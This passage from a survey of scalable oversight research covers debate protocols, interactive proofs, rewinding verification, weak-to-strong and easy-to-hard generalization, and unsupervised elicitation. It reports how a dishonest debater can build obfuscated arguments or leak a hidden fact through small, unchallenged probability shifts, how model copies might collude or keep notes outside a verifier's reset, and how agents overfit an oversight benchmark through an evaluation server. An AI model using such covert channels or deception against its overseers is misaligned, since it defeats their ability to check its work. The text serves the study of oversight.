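If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was copied, because the copy matches only one of them. If they have the same structure, the copy could equally well have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. A false claim therefore passes *k* rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is about one in a million after twenty rounds.

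This is an *interactive proof*, which *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines by two properties. The proof is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct claim, and *sound* if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect one, except with small probability. That probability comes from the verifier's own coin tosses, not from a sample of similar cases. An audit that finds no errors in 300 cases shows only that the average error rate is probably below 1%, but twenty rounds of the network test limit the chance of accepting one particular false claim to one in a million, however unusual the case.

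A *polynomial-time* verifier's running time grows as a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recall in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, interactive proofs let such a verifier check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation itself would take exponentially long. The class of problems solvable with that much memory is called *PSPACE*.

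This classical theorem does not directly apply to supervising AI, because it requires the verifier to know the inner workings of every step. Some steps may consist of asking a person for a judgment or looking something up in a database. Guan and colleagues treat such steps as calls to an *oracle*, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. The theorem, they note, fails for computations with arbitrary oracles, but debate can handle them.

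### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems on a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." After training, users can ask for an answer without running a debate.

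In one example of debate, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge might favor Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, so the debate should continue until neither side can add anything that would change the verdict. The judge doesn't have to hear about beaches or the weather, because each side pursues only the point it considers decisive.

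Their main theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Without any statements, the judge can settle only questions that it could answer alone. One statement is enough for questions that have a certificate. With two, Alice wins if she can say something that survives every possible reply from Bob. Each further turn adds another layer, and in symbols Alice wins when

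∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements and *H* is the judge. The formula is true if Alice can choose a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can choose a second, and so on until the judge rules for her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, for every problem in PSPACE there is a judge with whom perfect play leads to the right answer. Go shows why this is plausible. An amateur who could not choose a good move can still count the score at the end of a game between experts.

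### Narrowing a count to one number

Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice must then split that half in the same way. The table shows the debate with four intermediate steps left out.

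| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512–1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768–1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896–1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 992–1,023 | 6 | 5 |
| 1,000–1,007 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, only 1,001 remains, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge finds that 1,001 = 7 × 143, and Bob wins. The judge has done ten additions and one small check. Doubling the range adds only one more round, so a claim about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take 100 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could only have challenged a correct count and would have lost at the end.

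The judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies *cross-examination*, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, that step's result and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The count excludes anything a human judge would have to learn to understand the step.

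### A person as judge

People are less predictable judges than algorithms. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. The judge may not know what the terms mean but can still see whether the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. Alice can't keep moving her objection to earlier statements, because she has already said where the *first* mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this. People may misjudge sentences full of unfamiliar terms, or reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion.

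Even rare errors by the judge matter, because a dishonest debater can look for them. If a judge rules correctly on 99% of steps and the debater can steer the dispute toward any of 1,000 steps, the judge would rule wrongly on about ten of them, and the debater needs to find only one.

A small experiment in the 2018 paper shows both the promise of debate and this weakness. Two search programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier was right on 59.4% of images when it saw random pixels and on 88.9% after a debate. The lies that still succeeded tended to involve particular pairs of digits, such as a 4 passed off as a 9. The rules probably contributed, since debaters could reveal only inked pixels and an honest one could not point to a gap in the ink.

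### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime example, Bob could point to the wrong half because he knew the true counts. Debaters don't always have such knowledge. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, many of them on physics questions, and described the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

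Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one half is false. But to pick a false half at every split, he would have to be able to factor the number. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end up at a claim that is true.

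Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. They found the dishonest physics arguments more troubling because they looked so similar to honest ones. A debater can follow their recipe for a dishonest argument without knowing where the argument fails. She picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports her answer. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

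One side tells the judge that a mistake is unlikely, and the other says that there must be one somewhere. Every step in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is false, the judge must inspect 500 random steps for an even chance of finding it. Reviewers of long documents face the same search problem, which debate was supposed to solve by having an opponent point to the error.

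Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. They added that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer even when they could not write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

One solution is for the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a change to a program, this would mean documenting why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. In the *doubly-efficient debate* of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which takes this approach, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially many. Their protocols also handle systems that behave randomly better than the original game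 did. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the narrowing but no longer requires Bob to locate the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first published it in 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem. It works as follows:

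1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable a yes is.
2. Alice breaks the question into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until a person can judge what is left.

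In each round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its subclaims. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. The rewards grow each round so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late still recovers her earlier losses.

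Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice challenges is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and she gains little. If she repeats this one level down, his error shrinks to about one point.

The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice, because Bob can also spread small doubts over the subclaims of a sound argument. Her argument must therefore be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. If 200 of 300 studies are favorable, 50 of those, or a quarter, would have to be reversed to wipe out the majority, so ρ is 4. If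 each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%, even if the errors come in clusters. In a proof with 300 steps that must all be right, ρ is 300, and a 1% doubt about each step could undermine the conclusion completely.

The guarantee has two parts. In a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, an honest prover who can find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims earns an expected reward of at least

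1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator. Against any other prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power who can hold the average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small allowance that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. A prover who is right on 80% of questions therefore gets at most about 80% of what an honest one is sure of. The rule rewards correct answers on average, but the result of any single debate is only a noisy sign of who was right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives worst-case guarantees for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol.

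If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This is the safer way to fail, but it rules out many valid arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

The protocol could also require a lot of computation. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice could not present all 300 drug studies at once, so she would have to group them in layers, and every layer would have to be stable. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the right answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find such an estimator in some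 other way.

### Questioning one model from a saved state

Debate assumes that one of the two AI systems argues for the right answer. Two copies of the same model might instead share a mistake or cooperate against the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes this assumption for certain kinds of computation, but the verifier has to do much more work than in debate. Guan and colleagues reduce this work by letting the verifier save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask something else, which can't be done with a human witness.

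In this protocol, the model first works out a complete record of its computation, including what it claims the oracle answered at each point. The verifier asks for only a few entries and restores the model's saved state before each request. The model therefore has no memory of the other requests and can't adjust one answer to fit another. The effect is the same as if it had written down the whole record in advance.

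The method requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning its result stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. The result can then be wrong only if more than that share of the recorded answers are false, so random checks soon find a false one. If ε is 0.3, each check has at most a 0.7 chance of missing, so the chance that 80 checks all miss is less than one in a trillion. The full protocol accepts a wrong result at most a third of the time, and *R* runs reduce this bound to (1/3)ᴿ, or about one in 59,000 after ten runs.

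Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on majority votes of up to 67 million judgments by a digit classifier like the one in the 2018 experiment. The verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times, however large the vote was. Compared with computing the largest vote directly, the verifier took about an eighth as long and the prover about 60 times as long. The computation required matched the theory's predictions, but the task did not need the protocol. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a majority vote with about as little computation by sampling votes, without a prover.

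The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not reset. Coding agents can normally do this because they write files and run other programs, so the verifier would have to save and restore their whole environment. The guarantee is also limited to robust computations, and in many computations a single wrong answer changes the result.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies soundness to an ordinary user with one model. The user accepts an answer only because it has passed certain checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. In the network test, these chances could be multiplied because fresh coin tosses made the rounds independent. A person's checks may share a blind spot, so multiplying their chances could understate the risk of accepting a false claim.

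### A right verdict with a hidden purpose

Even a protocol that always led to the right verdict could have unwanted effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also suggests that the owner neglected maintenance. Every statement may be accurate and the verdict correct, but the choice of evidence serves a purpose that nobody asked the debater to pursue.

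They analyze a version of this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice reports a probability for each step of a random computation. She knows which of two values a hidden fact has, and she shifts all her reports slightly up or down accordingly. Bob can challenge only shifts that stand out from sampling noise. A shift small enough to escape challenge barely changes Alice's chance of winning, but over *T* steps with a shift of size Δ, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the transcript reveals a substantial part of it.

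This channel appears to be slow. In the paper's model, only shifts below 1/2,400 are safe for Alice at best, and at that size Δ²T does not reach 1 until the debate has nearly six million steps. The channel is therefore more of a concern for long automated transcripts than for an exchange of twenty sentences. Choosing which true facts to mention, as in the bridge example, could influence a judge much faster, but the theorems do not measure this. They also measure information rather than harm, and a judge might well want to know about the maintenance.

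Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also add up Alice's errors over many steps. Random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent shift accumulates, so Bob can detect smaller shifts by using a longer window. When the shift is large enough for Bob to detect in that window, Alice wins less than 1% of debates in which the truth is on her side, compared with at least 60% if she reports without a shift. The verifier has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only the strategy they studied, so Alice could look for another way to convey the same information.

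### Which of the four uses fit

The debate theorems apply only if a claim breaks down into small steps, the judge rules reliably on those steps, and training produces debaters who play well. The theorems do not establish that training will do this for any use. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should center on learning, not only on which answers a debate could certify. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports somewhat encouraging trials, in which human and AI judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time.

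Mathematics best meets the other two conditions. A fully written-out proof consists of small inferences. If the proof is in a formal language, a program can check them all, which makes debate unnecessary. Debate could be more useful for proofs in ordinary prose, where it might narrow a disagreement to one inference. However, a long proof is a typical unstable argument, and it can contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

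Debate can help check some claims about software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a code change in which the reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The two sides trace the disagreement to a library, and then to whether the version in use matches its documentation. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the change. Debate therefore suits claims that a particular bug exists. The claim that a large codebase has no serious bugs is much harder to check, because it depends on every part of the code and the AI that wrote it may not know where the faults are. Good test coverage would help, since the argument would then rest on many tests and could still hold if one of them were wrong.

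The case is weaker for rare-disease diagnosis. Experts combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether a genetic variant causes a disease, so a conclusion may hold even if one item is mistaken. A debate could settle what a patient's record contains or whether a published study reported the same variant. But the judge would also have to decide how much weight to give each item, which is often what specialists disagree about. Debate also cannot supply the result of a test that nobody has run.

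Protein design is the worst fit for debate. Debaters could dispute a simulation of the molecule step by step, but the verdict would be only as accurate as the simulation's physics. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, a new protein's behavior stays hidden until a laboratory tests it.

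## Experiments on models: from easy training tasks to hard test tasks

To study hard cases where nobody can grade an AI's answers, researchers can use hard cases with known answers as a stand-in. They hide those answers, train or select a model using only labels that a limited overseer could have supplied, and then score the model against the hidden answers. In some experiments the labels are correct but cover only easy questions, while in others they cover hard questions but contain many mistakes. These experiments test whether training can make a system answer correctly where its labels were wrong or missing, whereas statistical reweighting estimates how an existing system performs on unchecked cases.

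A common score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. It compares a strong "student" model with the weak supervisor that labeled its training data, and with a ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on the correct answers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the faulty labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative PGR means that the student did worse than its supervisor.

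The PGR can make the training look more effective than it was. If the strong model could already answer 80% of the questions before it was trained on the task, the weak labels made it worse, even though the PGR is 0.5. Computing both the student's accuracy and the ceiling also requires correct answers, so nobody can calculate a PGR for a task that nobody can grade.

### Weak supervisors and easy questions

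Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human overseers and larger ones, up to GPT-4, as stand-ins for AI that surpasses people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. *Pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text, used about ten million times as much computation for the largest model as for the smallest.

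The students almost always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were close in size.
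- On predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. This is the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots.

A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. When they changed the training to reward a student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradicted the label, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student. No method they tried worked on every task.

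Some students improved early in training and then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 percentage points to the PGR, compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers, so Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and do not offer it as a method.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, kept the labels correct but restricted them to easy questions. They were testing *easy-to-hard generalization*, which means carrying over performance from tasks people can label to tasks they cannot. Their score starts from the strong model with no training on the task, which avoids the flattery described above:

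gap recovered = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

All three accuracies are for hard questions. The main model was the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. Showing the model eight or ten easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. When the jump was wider, from school science to college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

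Training on easy examples could even work better than training on hard ones. In one comparison on college questions, it gave better results on hard questions once labelers got at least 10% of the easy examples wrong and twice that share of the hard ones.

Ten school questions are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples drew out knowledge the model already had, and they could not rule out that it had seen the test questions during pretraining. The result is therefore encouraging for getting a model to use what it knows, but it provides little evidence about questions whose answers the model could not have learned from human writing.

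### Finer difficulty levels

Later work found smaller gains. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how hard AI models find them, not by how hard people do. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six public test sets and fitted a formula from educational testing:

P(model is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

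A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher. Kordi and colleagues sorted each test set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training on one group helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighboring groups, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upward. When the gap in difficulty was wide enough, some models did worse than before training. On school science questions, training on one level made almost no difference at any other level.

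Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from the meaning of "hard." Kordi and colleagues found almost no relation between most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and difficulty for models. Questions that people find hard can include many that are easy for models, so earlier studies may have tested a smaller jump in difficulty than they seemed to. But human difficulty still matters for oversight, because it determines which questions people can label. Together, the two studies suggest that labels on easy cases help much more with cases that are hard only for people than with cases that are also hard for the AI.

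The training method probably matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and their smallest group held about 76 questions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training models on 802 small problems about networks of points and lines, then testing them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. These problems are well suited to training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones because the same procedure works for small and large networks, whereas a hard diagnosis may require a different procedure from an easy one.

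*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher model corrected a student's own attempts at mathematics problems. Students that practiced on grade-school problems and students that practiced on very hard ones finished within two points of each other, and both groups generally scored lower than students that practiced on a varied mixture. This is weaker evidence for the question here than it looks, because the teacher could give useful feedback at every level of difficulty, while an overseer can't do so for cases that are hard to check.

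### Supervisors in unfamiliar territory

In the original weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had learned from. People asked to judge an AI's hardest work may be less familiar with that kind of work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used an older image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise a much stronger one. AlexNet learned from ordinary photographs and then labeled similar photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 types of degradation, the stronger model ended up performing worse than AlexNet.

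They also tested real changes of setting. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row has no change of setting. In the other rows, the supervisor had to label data from camera locations, hospitals or time periods that differed from those it had learned from.

| Images | Supervisor | Student | Student using RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
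| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |

The ordinary student recovered about 61% of the gap on familiar photographs, but an average of only 2% in the three new settings. RAVEN, the team's remedy, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains only on examples where they all agree, then on all the examples while learning how much weight to give each supervisor. In most runs, it gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct answers.

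RAVEN still recovered an average of only 16% of the gap with three supervisors. The supervisors shared one design and differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human experts. RAVEN begins by treating unanimous labels as correct, so it would probably do badly when all the supervisors make the same mistake.

The team's results on text were more mixed, and one shows how unstable the PGR can be. On a set of product reviews, the supervisor was right 69.7% of the time and the ceiling model 71.3%. A student that scored 66.3% had a PGR of about −2.2, although it was only 3.4 points worse than its supervisor.

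A high PGR in one setting can also fail to carry over to another. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a contest on a chat dataset with two small open models. Human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains vanished in production. The agents could keep whatever scored well on that dataset because they had access throughout to an evaluation server, which nobody could build for a task without known answers.

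### Drawing out knowledge without labels

If training mostly draws out what a model already knows, labels may be unnecessary. *Unsupervised elicitation* tries to get accurate answers from a pretrained model without any labels from people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that make sense together, and gives each candidate set *D* a score:

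U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Consider these four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

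Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. Calling 2 and 4 true fits a single idea of harmlessness that the model already has, so each label helps predict the others. Calling 2 and 3 true also avoids contradiction, but those labels predict each other less well and score lower. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

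There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time, resolving contradictions between them. It keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck on an early mistake, but it keeps fewer of these as the search continues.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels they had found and compared them with models trained on labels from the answer key or from people:

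| Task | Labels from the answer key | Labels from people | Labels found by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a word problem correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a question true? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The blog task comes closest to the situation this research is meant for. Five people who tried to identify the bloggers' gender were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been unreliable. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers had ground truth that did not depend on anyone's judgment of the writing.

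The method cannot find a standard that the model has no reason to apply. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which poem was better without telling it about this preference. The model did no better than guessing. The failure is easy to spot when the intended standard is known and arbitrary, but harder when the model applies a plausible standard that differs slightly from the intended one.

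*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Many rules can fit a small number of labels, and a preference for coherent answers selects the rule that is simplest to describe using the pretrained model. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to which rules are likely, since it has learned from the largest sample of data. This is a reason to trust coherence on subjects people have written about accurately, but if their writing repeats the same mistake, the coherent answers could be wrong.

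### Three conditions missing from the usual tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary test sets make these methods look better than they are. In such sets, truth tends to be the most noticeable difference between answers, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer the model could know. The team built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

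The experiments tested two families of methods on versions of the open model Llama 3.1. A *prompting* method gives the model a question about whether a claim is true and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible replies. In the "bootstrapped" version, the model's own answers from one round serve as examples in the next.

*Probes* are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team ran each claim through the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no," and looked for a pattern that separated the two versions. One unsupervised probe, CCS, is fitted to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the pattern along which the pairs differ most. The team trained an easy-to-hard probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

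**Features more noticeable than truth.** The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many word problems. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more noticeable to the model.

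The effect was stronger when the competing feature was political. When the task was to identify which statements by public figures were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA probes. When the task was to identify sexually explicit online comments, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness or better. A user who saw only the labels would have no obvious sign that they reflected a different feature from the one intended.

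**Unbalanced data.** People searching for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. The team tested this with sequences of computer commands, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where guessing scores 0.5. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from it scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those examples, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one.

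On word problems, CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong. The team had expected both imbalances to hurt performance.

The command data have a flaw that could affect the scores. A weaker AI model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could have identified some safe sequences by detecting that model's commands.

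**Impossible tasks.** A useful method should give intermediate scores to questions that have no answer it could know. The team mixed word problems with political opinions, such as a view on how the law should treat gun ownership, and measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of math scores / variance of all scores

If the mathematical and political claims have the same average score and the same standard deviation, the relative confidence is 50%. If the standard deviation of the political scores is only a quarter of that of the mathematical ones, it rises to 94%. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, often scoring opinions about as confidently as arithmetic.

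Canavan and colleagues also tested two ways of doing better. The first combined unsupervised training, meant to find patterns that matter in the hard data, with easy labels, meant to rule out irrelevant ones. The second combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth, and weighted them either by agreement with the group or by accuracy on the easy questions. Both methods helped in some cases, such as with the PCA probes on political statements, but neither was reliable.

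The researchers did not test some obvious candidates, including fine-tuning, weak-to-strong training, and methods that let the model reason in writing before it answers. The tests also made things easier for unsupervised probes in one respect. Such a probe can separate two groups of claims without indicating which group is true, and the researchers used the correct answers to decide. In real use, someone would have to decide without those answers.

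Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about silent failure. Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody has correct answers, so nobody there would notice if it stopped working.

### Can anyone measure success on tasks nobody can grade?

Bowkis and colleagues turn this worry into a general objection. They distinguish the *true task*, which people want an AI to do, from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to grade. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests do not really measure honesty, an AI could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments. To find out whether its experiments were bad, someone would have to grade them, which people could not do.

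Suppose two AI systems give the same correct answers on every case that people can grade. On the remaining cases, one gives the right answer and the other gives the answer a human expert would have believed. No test on the gradable cases, however large, can distinguish them. Training on human labels could realistically produce the second system, because it rewards predicting what the labelers will say. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating human errors than the student models in their experiments were at imitating small models.

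Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could understand generalization well enough to predict it without grading the true task, or they could find a way to grade the true task, perhaps with debate or another form of scalable oversight. If the grading worked, developers could train on it directly, though it might take fewer resources to train on a proxy and use the grading as a check.

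Defenders of withheld-answer experiments can reply that all testing involves some extrapolation. Researchers cannot measure whether a training method succeeds on a task that nobody can grade, but they can measure how often it succeeds on tasks that its overseers could not grade and someone else could. If it works in many fields, including some its designers never used while developing it, that is a reason to expect it to work in the next one. Bowkis and colleagues accept part of this argument, and recommend rehearsing on tasks that experts can grade and non-experts cannot, and on research completed after a model's training cutoff.

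The reply is strongest when a method fails. If a method follows a professor's opinion rather than the right answer on tasks where researchers can check, there is little reason to trust it on tasks where they can't. Success is harder to interpret, because the hard tasks in these experiments are usually ones people have already solved. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels.

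The model may therefore have read the solution, though using research from after its training cutoff largely avoids this. In a small test by Burns and colleagues, a student that had learned from images without any labels still did much better than its supervisor. This suggests the effect does not depend entirely on the student having seen people do the task.

The correct answers in a rehearsal often come from expert judgment, and this difference from the real case is harder to remove. A system that learned to say what the best experts believe would score perfectly, then repeat the experts' mistakes on questions they get wrong. This would show up in a rehearsal only if the correct answers came from another source, such as the bloggers' own statements. In medicine, tests on diseases absent from training come closer to the real case, provided something other than the same experts' opinion confirms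 the diagnosis.

Researchers also use the correct answers while they develop a method, for example to choose among versions. Burns and colleagues checked their results against them many times, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. A stricter test would fix the whole method in advance, apply it to questions that are still open, and score its answers as those questions are resolved. Like back-testing, it would cover only questions that someone eventually settles.

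## Experiments with human judges who know less than the AI

In most of the experiments above, a small model stood in for the human overseer. Other experiments test whether people, with an AI's help, can judge answers they normally could not. As before, the researchers know the correct answers.

### Sandwiching

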